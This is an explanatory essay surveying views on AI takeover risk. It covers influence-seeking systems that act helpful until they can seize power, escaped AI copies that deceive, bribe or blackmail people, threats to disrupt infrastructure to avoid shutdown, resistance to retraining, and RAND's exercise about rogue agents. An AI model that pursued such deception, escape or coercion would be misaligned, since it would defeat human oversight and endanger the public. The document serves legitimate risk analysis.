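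Other experts expect people to keep a place in a heavily automated economy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "replacement doctrine". Even its supporters who expect AI to do nearly all the work think people will still take part as owners of capital and as consumers. For years this could look the same as relative disempowerment, since people would own shares and buy goods in both cases. The two views differ on whether owners could still direct their businesses.

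### Correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think that people would be too dependent on AI to switch it off. Trial and error makes AI good at pursuing whatever people can measure, which may differ from what they want. A police force that wants less crime might train AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might succeed by discouraging complaints. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while AI advisers misled them about what their money achieved.

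People would fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human judgement, and people would need AI to make them too. Most people might never agree that something had gone badly wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a time.

The essay also describes a sudden breakdown. Training might produce some AI systems that try to increase their own influence. These systems would behave well at first, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. People would see occasional failures and broadly understand the danger, but reducing it would be expensive. If people fixed each small failure promptly, they might never get a warning serious enough to justify the expense.

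At some point society would be unable to recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at about the same time. The failure would probably start during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. The shock would cause a few systems to malfunction, creating conditions that other systems had not encountered in training, and those systems would malfunction too. Frightened people would make mistakes that added to the disruption. Influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating because they would now gain more by securing power after the catastrophe than by continuing to be useful.

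Ordinary software could also cause a cascade like this. But people can usually rebuild after an accident, whereas in this scenario they would also face capable systems that they probably could not get rid of. Christiano doubted that people could withstand such a failure unless they had made a large, and possibly very expensive, effort to reduce their dependence on machines.

The scenario depends on training producing influence-seeking systems. Christiano thought this very plausible but did not know how common such systems would be. Carl Shulman commented that readers might overlook the role of force. He read the scenario as one in which armies would by then be robotic and people could not defeat them even if they united. On this reading, the systems would gain their positions because people depended on them, but military power would prevent people from removing them.

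*Takeover Not Required* and *What failure looks like* also assume that AI spreads widely before the danger becomes acute. Christiano acknowledged that this is less likely if AI improves very quickly, because the same problems might then arise inside a single laboratory.

### Competition and human checks

The example of the two trading firms assumes that the AI is reliable, so the firm that checks it gains little. If the AI occasionally makes a huge mistake, checking may be worthwhile, but firms that check may still lose out to rivals that don't. Suppose a firm that checks its AI earns £100 million a year. A rival that doesn't check earns £120 million, but has a 5% chance each year of a mistake that costs £1 billion. The rival's average profit is £70 million a year. However, it has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without the mistake and looking like the better business throughout,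 and by then investors may have abandoned the careful firm.

A rule that applies to every firm removes this disadvantage. All importers of food into the United States must give advance notice, so none can lawfully gain an advantage by skipping it. Some checks also bring in money. In the study by Rekik and colleagues, counting stock raised sales.

People can oversee an AI system without approving every decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends restricting what an AI system can do without further authorisation, so that people can concentrate on the decisions that matter most. A trading firm could let its AI make thousands of small trades and require approval for any that put more than £10 million at risk. The person giving approval would need usable evidence, enough time and the authority to refuse. If the firm cut back on any of these, the approval would mean little, even though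 the firm could still report that a human approved every large trade.

People may find it harder to keep expertise than authority. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI is likely to take over this work too. A manager deciding whether £10 million was the right limit might then have to ask another AI system.

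Rules need political support, and Jedlička (2026) expects AI to provoke organised movements for and against it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that scenarios like the one by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of depending on AI could therefore lead people to resist it before they depended on it. Some countries might also adopt AI more slowly than others and so keep their older methods in working order.

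The criticism overlooks part of the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the problem and act together, and answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. *What failure looks like* predicts popular campaigns for reform, but also that they will be poorly directed and that any country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. None of these works measures how strong the opposition would be. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but does not show that the opposition would win.

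### Rival AI systems

If competing companies supply AI, people might remove one dangerous system and give its work to the others, provided the others have enough spare capacity. Suppose three providers each handle a third of a country's grocery orders, and each could take on 10% more. If the government bans one, the other two can absorb only a fifth of its work. To absorb all of it, each would need room for 50% more orders, and somebody would have to pay for that capacity even in years when it wasn't used.

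The other systems must also be free of the same fault. Suppose each of the three has a 1% chance of failing each year. If the causes are unrelated, all three will fail in the same year about once in a million years. If half of each system's failures come from a shared component, all three will fail together about once in 200 years. Similar systems can also make the same bad decision without breaking down. For example, three forecasting models trained on similar sales records might all order too little before the same holiday.

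Wei Dai, commenting on *What failure looks like*, suggested that rival AI systems might combine. People in large organisations spend much of their effort on coordination, which AI systems could avoid by merging their goals or becoming copies of one another. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, but others would permit mergers in order to gain an advantage, and one system might eventually control a whole economy. Christiano replied that this would add to the risk without changing the broad outline.

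Whether rival AI systems would join forces matters more for removing a single system than for a general shutdown. If every firm relied on one AI system or another, switching them all off would do more harm than people could accept, however fiercely the systems competed. But if only one was dangerous, independent rivals could make the harm from removing it acceptable.

### Fallbacks and the cost of removal

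*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats growing dependence as reversible. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over can make it easier to stop using AI.

People can also remove AI in stages, which the hospital example leaves out. A hospital could withdraw it from one task and restore it if patients suffered. A grocer could place one region's orders by hand for a day each month, which would keep staff in practice and show what they could no longer do. The test would be limited because staff from other regions could help, which they could not do if every region stopped at once. Plans to hire temporary clerks in an emergency could also fall short if many companies needed them at once, since ten grocers may all be counting on the same people.

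Even a perfect fallback would not preserve the benefits of AI. A hospital that returned smoothly to its old methods would still save 100 fewer lives a week. People might accept that for a few days to prevent a disaster, but not for a year because of a suspicion.

A firm that counts only its own losses may also drop a fallback that is worth keeping for society. Suppose keeping the clerks costs a grocer £15 million a year. The protection is worth £10 million a year to the grocer and another £20 million to its customers and suppliers, who would also suffer if the grocer could not stop a dangerous system. The grocer will dismiss the clerks, although the total benefit of keeping them is twice the cost. A legal requirement to keep a fallback, or a payment from those who benefit, could change this. Either measure would have to come early, because once people stop training for the work, the grocer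 may be unable to hire clerks at any price.

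## The view that hostile AI could use disruption as a weapon

Some writers worry that AI systems could escape human control and attack firms from outside, while those who think AI could become too useful to switch off worry mostly about systems that firms chose to install. In an outside attack, a grocer who had never bought an AI product could still lose stock records, fuel deliveries and card payments, because all of these rely on ordinary computers. A practised fallback would help the grocer, as it would in any other stoppage.

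Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the fear that a powerful system might evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown and cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack. Escape became easier to imagine in July 2026, when The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reported that AI agents built on OpenAI models had got out of a security test and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Stopping a country's food and fuel supplies would be a much larger task than that break-in.

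### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large philanthropic foundation and later joined the AI company Anthropic, made an early case for this view in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He asked whether AI systems could overthrow humanity if they tried together, leaving aside why they might want to. He concluded that they could, even if each was only about as capable as a skilled person.

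Karnofsky's argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough, but even a tenth as many would be 30 million workers, who could earn money to rent more computers.

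Those copies would need servers, and people could attack or disconnect the places where most of the copies ran. Karnofsky therefore expected hostile systems to behave well at first while they arranged somewhere safe to run. They might bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or secretly use a company's own machines while appearing to work for it. From there they could break into computers around the world until they could disable most of other people's equipment. They could also build up enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack them, as governments do with some small countries today.

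Karnofsky thinks using AI sparingly would not remove the danger. One escaped system could copy itself onto a few servers, recruit human allies and buy more computing power with the money it made. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade shares.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly argues that AI far more capable than people could gain bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. It also argues that such an AI could avoid being shut down by spreading copies of itself or persuading people to leave it running.

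Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. One anonymous contributor expected AI to be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030, and thought hostile aims could well go unnoticed unless developers did more to detect them. In another comment, a contributor predicted many narrower systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as managing a power grid, rather than a single superintelligent one.

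### Coercing, disabling and distracting

Karnofsky's essay mentions blackmail, disabled equipment and deterrence, and an attacker would pursue each of these differently. Suppose a hostile AI system has gained access to the computers that schedule a country's fuel deliveries. It could try to coerce the government by threatening to stop deliveries unless it was left alone, which would work only if the government gave in. It could instead stop deliveries so that the engineers and soldiers sent to disconnect it ran out of fuel, which would disable the response even if the government refused to give in. It could also stop deliveries as a distraction, to keep officials busy with shortages while it copied itself to new servers.

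| Aim | Does the attacker need to state a demand? | Does it help the attacker to stay hidden? | When is the damage useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | Yes | No, because people must know whom to obey | Mainly while it is still a threat |
| Disable | No | Yes | For as long as people would otherwise respond |
| Distract | No | Yes, especially if people blame someone else | Until the attacker finishes its other task |

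*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a hypothetical day in 2030 when Americans lose electricity and phone service and cannot withdraw money or buy food or fuel. The government does not know who attacked or why. Such an attack could disable or distract people, but it could not coerce them, because they would not know what to concede.

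An attacker trying to disable a response would also want to prevent repairs. Axios reported that Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that AI could help hostile states cut the power and disable the backup systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hostile system that disables defences and strikes when people would find it hardest to coordinate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that disruption in one area can also weaken the institutions responsible for another. Police officers guarding supermarkets, for example, cannot also guard power stations. But the same analysis warns that showing how AI could cause harm does not show that the harm would be permanent.

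### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how officials might respond to an attack of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and was designed for 10 to 16 people with no preparation. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

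The groups had 11 to 14 members each, for a total of 50 people. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants had to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

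The second turn is set about a week later. Participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

Every group debated who was behind the attack, because the answer determined whether the United States should treat China as an enemy or a partner. If China had done it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If AI agents had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

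An AI system that wanted to distract people would gain a lot by making its attack look like China's. It would have more time to spread, and it might turn the two leading AI powers against each other.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. They found that they lacked much of what they needed:

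- **Knowledge of the attacker.** They wanted to trace an attack quickly, tell an accident from a deliberate act, and study the AI system involved. Much of the necessary expertise is in private companies, and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information.
- **A way to shut down selected systems.** Every group wanted to switch off the riskiest machines without switching off everything, but participants did not know which ones were most vulnerable. They would also need help from manufacturers, some of them abroad.
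- **Backups and communications.** Every group wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would use to organise a response.
- **Plans and contacts.** Participants had no detailed response plan. Every group wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis.

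Two groups could not agree on what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. In the second turn, every group also looked for ways to attack the agents, including drastic ones, but was unsure which would work.

An exercise like this can reveal what informed people would want to know in a crisis, and which of their plans conflict. Girven, also of RAND, describes the series as a way to bring structured feedback to a largely speculative area of policy. The exercise cannot show that AI agents can carry out such an attack, because its designers assumed that they had. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that judgement depended on how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. The exercise also did not test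 the measures that participants asked for. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some of these measures to future groups to see whether they help.

The AI's assumed capability can determine the outcome of an exercise. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, a published forecast of very rapid AI progress. The players shut down the AI everywhere, but took a few months to secure everything. By then a highly intelligent copy was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. If the designers had assumed a less capable copy, the same shutdown might have counted as a victory.

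### How large an attack would need to be

Past cyberattacks on infrastructure have done little damage by comparison. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined what it would take for people using AI to cause $100 billion of damage. They would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is some 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, which was roughly equivalent to 70,000 people losing power for a day.

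GovAI found no single technical step that would stop such an attack. The main obstacle was organising the many skills needed to attack dozens or hundreds of targets. An attack causing $10 billion of damage looked considerably easier.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, likewise notes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts. If hundreds of millions of AI copies could work together, to use Karnofsky's figure, a shortage of skilled staff would no longer hold an attacker back. The record of human attacks would then be a poor guide, though it is more informative about attackers who still have to recruit and manage people.

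In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview, Karnofsky himself said that people overrate the risk of cyberattacks on infrastructure. He said that operators generally restart the system by hand within a few hours, and that Russia's attacks of this kind on Ukraine had achieved little. He could imagine catastrophic attacks, but thought they would require an AI system that could replace a whole team of specialists, and by then he expected other dangers to be greater.

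AI has advanced since that interview, and CSIS cited Anthropic's 2026 decision to hold back its Claude Mythos model as a reason to take large attacks more seriously. But the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in an advisory that they expected AI mainly to speed up and enlarge existing kinds of attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026). McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that, as of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. Restarting by hand also requires people who know how, so Karnofsky's reassurance would weaken if firms dismissed them.

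### Whether a threat would work

An attacker able to do serious damage might still fail to coerce anyone. People have reason to give in only if refusing looks worse than complying. Let L be the loss from an attack, p the chance that it happens if people refuse, and q the chance that it happens even if they comply. Giving in makes sense when:

cost of the demand < (p − q) × L

Suppose the attack would cost £10 billion, and people think it is 70% likely if they refuse a demand and 10% likely if they comply. Complying saves them an expected £6 billion, so they should accept any demand that costs less than that. The limit falls to £1 billion if they think the attack is 60% likely even after they comply, and to zero if they think it is certain either way.

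For a threat of disruption to work, people must believe both that the AI would carry it out and that it would hold back if they complied. The second may be harder to believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that AI agents may earn little trust by default, because they can deceive and hide what they do, and because their operators can easily create or delete them. A government that reached a deal with one copy of an AI might also wonder whether the other copies would keep it.

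The threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the attacker. According to GovAI, fear of retaliation seems to keep powerful states from attacking each other's power grids in peacetime. An AI system with copies in many countries has no territory to bomb, but an attack could still hurt it. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky, like Christiano, thought a hostile system might gain more by staying helpful, because open destruction would lead people to use AI less, watch it more closely or shut it off.

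People must also be able to meet the demand. A government can comply with "leave these servers running" by doing nothing, and could check fairly easily that its own agencies were obeying, but it could not promise that every company and foreign government would leave the servers alone. Agreeing to give up control of the armed forces permanently would be harder still, because people would have no protection if the system later asked for more. Modest demands, such as the freedom to keep operating, are therefore more likely to work. Karnofsky expected a heavily armed AI base to gain that freedom by deterrence.

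Destruction can make a threat more believable, but it also uses up what the attacker has to threaten with. Suppose an AI system can disable ten ports, causing £1 billion in losses at each. At first people think an attack is 20% likely if they refuse its demands and 10% likely if they comply, so they would give up at most £1 billion. The system then disables one port, and people raise the first figure to 70%. They would now give up as much as £5.4 billion to protect the remaining nine. If the system disables all ten, people have no reason to give it anything unless it can undo the damage, in which case they might pay to have the ports working again.

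Human attackers may face a similar choice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attacker who wants to be able to black out a large part of the US grid at short notice during a future international crisis, while causing too little damage to make retaliation certain. An AI system that only wanted to disable a response would not need such restraint, or anyone's trust. A failed attempt at coercion could also turn into an attack meant to disable a response.

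### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both would prefer one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that rational states go to war mainly because they hide information about their strength and resolve, or because they cannot commit to an agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how those systems make decisions.

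A government might not know whether an AI system that threatened to disrupt its ports had access to their computers or was bluffing. The system could prove its access by naming the computers it had entered, but engineers would then repair them, and the threat would disappear.

It is harder for two sides to commit to an agreement when one is quickly growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI system are in conflict over resources worth 100. If they fought today, people would have an 80% chance of winning, but whoever won, people would lose 15 in the fight and the AI system would lose 10. Fighting is therefore worth 65 to people and 10 to the AI system on average, so both would do better if people took 80 of the resources and the AI system took 20.

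Now suppose the AI system will improve so much by next year that people's chance of winning falls to 40%. Fighting would then be worth 50 to the AI system, so it would no longer accept 20, and people could keep at most 50. If people foresee this, they do better to fight today, which is worth 65 to them, even though both sides would have preferred the original split.

An AI system that expected people to reason this way would have a motive to attack first too. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides could face this pressure even if both preferred to cooperate. A promise that the AI system could not break would remove the problem in the example, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests giving AI agents ways to bind themselves. But the paper also warns that parties might race to commit themselves first. For example, if a government were bound to shut down any escaped system and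 an AI system were bound to retaliate against any shutdown, neither could back down.

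## The view that AI needs people as much as people need AI

An AI system that wrecked the economy might also wreck itself, because it runs on electricity and hardware that people supply. Some writers therefore expect mutual dependence to restrain both sides. In Emerson's terms, neither side has an advantage if each needs the other equally. Whether the need is equal depends on how long AI could run without human work and how many workers it would have to keep.

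### Why killing everyone could be suicidal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in a blog post that the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations and make and fit the parts that keep the grid working. GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

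A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. But AI Impacts argues that it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and that people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own grid more easily than lying about its aims. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power, though AI Impacts accepts that it might still kill people and itself, as some humans do.

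One reader objected that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it does not look for ways around them. Suppose, for example, that a chip lasts six years in use. An AI that ran on a tenth of the world's AI chips and kept the rest as spares could continue for about 60 years, if the spares did not deteriorate and it could install them. Electricity is a much tighter limit. A grid with no staff would probably fail within days or weeks, and a data centre's backup generators need fuel deliveries.

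RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer reported in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. He wrote that engineered diseases, or a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, could in principle kill everyone, but either would be immensely difficult to arrange.

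The team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to operate without people to maintain it. The last matters because even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to keep running while society collapsed to reach them. But these are requirements for extinction, and an AI could gain a great deal of power without killing everyone.

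### Salib and Goldstein's trading game

Mutual need could also keep the peace through trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat people and AI as two players who can attack or ignore each other. The AI they have in mind has roughly human abilities. It has some chance of escaping control, but it could also lose a fight. To attack means to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so people attack an AI if they shut it down or retrain it. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

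| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had ignored each other.

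Salib and Goldstein point out that current law treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company can therefore delete a system whose goals differ from its own, and the courts and police will support the company. They think the company gains from the deletion, but everyone may suffer if the AI retaliates.

A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem, because anything it gave to AI would come at people's expense, and AI systems would expect people to withdraw it later. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should instead be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, but not a promise by AI to leave humanity alone, because no court would be left if the AI broke it.

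In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A side can gain up to 5,000 by attacking, but that ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is only a rough guide to AI, because none of these groups could copy itself or suddenly become far more capable.

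### What would break the arrangement

In the model, an attacker's total is always 5,000, even if it has already earned more than that from trade. A real attacker might keep its earlier earnings. Peace would then depend entirely on future trades, and each side would always have to expect at least 1,667 more of them. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack then. Expecting this, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

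They leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. But strong discounting would prevent cooperation altogether. Suppose there is a small chance after each trade that trading stops for some unrelated reason. If that chance is more than 1 in 1,667, the expected value of all future trade never reaches 5,000. With one trade a day, the limit is about a 20% chance of stopping each year. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within a year or two would be well over that limit, unless it cared about its successors' gains as much as its own.

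Fear can also cause an attack when trade is worth more than fighting. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack as well, since it then gets 1,000 and not zero. Let V be the value of future trade to each side. Keeping the peace pays only if the chance that the other side will do the same is greater than:

1,000 / (V − 4,000)

| Trades still to come | Value to each side (V) | Chance of peace from the other side needed to keep the peace |
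|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 8,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

At 1,667 trades, then, even slight distrust would lead to war. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI is still too weak to be a threat. People would be giving up something they could have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

Trade must also remain worthwhile as AI improves. Suppose an AI could repair a server with a robot, but controlling the robot would take computing time worth £500 in other work. Hiring a technician for £300 is cheaper, even if the technician is slower. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it can last even after AI becomes better than people at every task.

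It works in this example because computing time is scarce and the technician does not use any. If energy were the scarce resource, the AI would have to count the energy that goes into the technician's food and heating. If the AI could make the repair with less energy, it would gain by doing the work itself and taking the energy that keeps people alive. The incentive to trade would also disappear if AI became so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing and did not need human work.

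Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to postpone this. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight. People could also build an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI attacked. Since most ordinary computing uses other chips, this might hurt AI much more than it would hurt people.

### Keeping people at work

An AI that needed workers could try to control them rather than kill them. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult, because the AI would need so many people in so many countries to cooperate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes the possibility more seriously. In a January 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that AI might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed. She also thought it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep control while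 depending on people for important physical tasks.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that if people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked over any further plan, and could use some people against others. Force might not be necessary. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that people already work hard to build the data centres, chips and power supplies that AI would want.

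AI's need for workers would give them power only if they could act together. An AI could replace one technician who refused to repair a data centre, but it would be in serious trouble if every technician refused. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Forty million, for example, would be about 0.5% of the world's population. These workers would need food and medical care, so an AI would have to preserve much of the ordinary economy, but it could still do without most people.

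The number might also fall before robots are ready. Lee thinks AI could eventually run a society by instructing willing people who wore cameras and earpieces, and that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do all the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous factories, because it requires better thinking but not better machines.

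Lee believes such a society would still need far more than a few thousand people, because the work is spread over many places. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and a broken cable needs someone who can climb the pole. Cotra thinks it is plausible that millions of robots could do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people to help them. If she is right, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

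### How far AI is from self-sufficiency

Self-sufficient AI could keep its own power and hardware running and make its own repairs without human work. Under Cotra's stricter definition, it could also keep making copies of itself indefinitely if everyone died. To do that, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, build power stations and solve new problems as supplies ran out. Cotra says AI clearly cannot do this today.

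Cotra puts the chance that it will happen within ten years at more than 50%, and thinks it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen. Both are informed guesses, and Cotra says she most wants a detailed map of which jobs in AI production people still do.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra understands that manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though these are not yet very useful. She suspects that their main weakness is their software, in which case better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object with the right amount of force because they lack the sensitive touch of a human hand. They also wear out,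 and even a clever robot is of little use if it has to go back to the factory every week with a broken elbow motor.

Lee is cautious partly because of what he saw with simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, he reported on small delivery robots that already worked well on pavements, and he expected them to spread widely. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He expects the move from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

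A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 useful robots this year and double their output every year. They would have made about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. Cotra's forecast would therefore require useful robots very soon, faster growth, or a smaller robot workforce. She also allows that highly intelligent AI might instead invent tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

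Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if all the staff of the world's chip factories disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because demand for chips is growing faster than factories can meet it. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee thinks firms will often find it cheaper to automate 95–99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest.

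If Cotra is right about the commercial pressure, AI Impacts' claim that people would notice an AI practising to live without them is weaker. Companies would run the tests themselves, in public, and people would notice the falling costs without seeing the tests as a warning. In a paper on robots, RAND warned that combining human-level AI with agile, dexterous machines could create serious vulnerabilities, and it found no straightforward way to regulate the riskiest combinations.

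### Which threats remain believable

An AI system that depends on people could still outlast a city in a short dispute. If it stopped placing the city's food orders, shops that hold little stock would begin to run out within days, while the AI's chips could last for years if engineers left the electricity on. If they cut the power to its data centres, the AI would stop at once or when its backup power ran out. But its files would still exist, and someone could restart it months later, whereas people cannot survive that long without food.

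Cutting an AI's power is a strong threat because the AI could not count on anyone to restart it, or to leave its goals unchanged if they did. To carry out the threat, people would have to know where copies of the AI were running and be able to manage without the other services in the same data centres. The threat would be weaker if copies were running in several countries, since one government could cut the power while another left it on.

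Until AI is self-sufficient, killing everyone or permanently destroying the power grid would also shut down the AI. A threat to do either is therefore hard to believe, at least if the AI wants to survive and does not already expect people to delete it. The threat would still be dangerous if the AI wrongly thought it could manage without people.

Mutual dependence does much less to prevent limited threats. An AI could close one port for a week without endangering its own supply of chips or electricity. The main risk to the AI would be how people responded. Mutual dependence would also protect some countries more than others. An AI would have good reason not to disrupt Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, but it might lose nothing by disrupting a country with no chip factories and few data centres.

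AI's need for people doesn't make it easier for people to switch it off, because a grocer with no fallback would lose just as much trade in a shutdown whether or not AI needed people.

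## The view that fragile systems are the danger, whatever AI wants

Some researchers see fragile systems as the main danger because a grocer with no fallback loses the same sales whether a hostile AI, a criminal or a faulty update stops its ordering system. They think people can make these systems more robust without first settling what AI might want. If a shop can order by hand, an accident does less harm, and nobody gains much by threatening the shop's software.

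### Accidents nobody intends

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of business. Jackson builds on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow explains why some systems have serious accidents however carefully people run them.

Perrow blamed the combination of two features. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, so one fault might start a fire while another silences the alarm. In a tightly coupled system, events move quickly and there is little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a lecturer who falls ill can teach the class next week.

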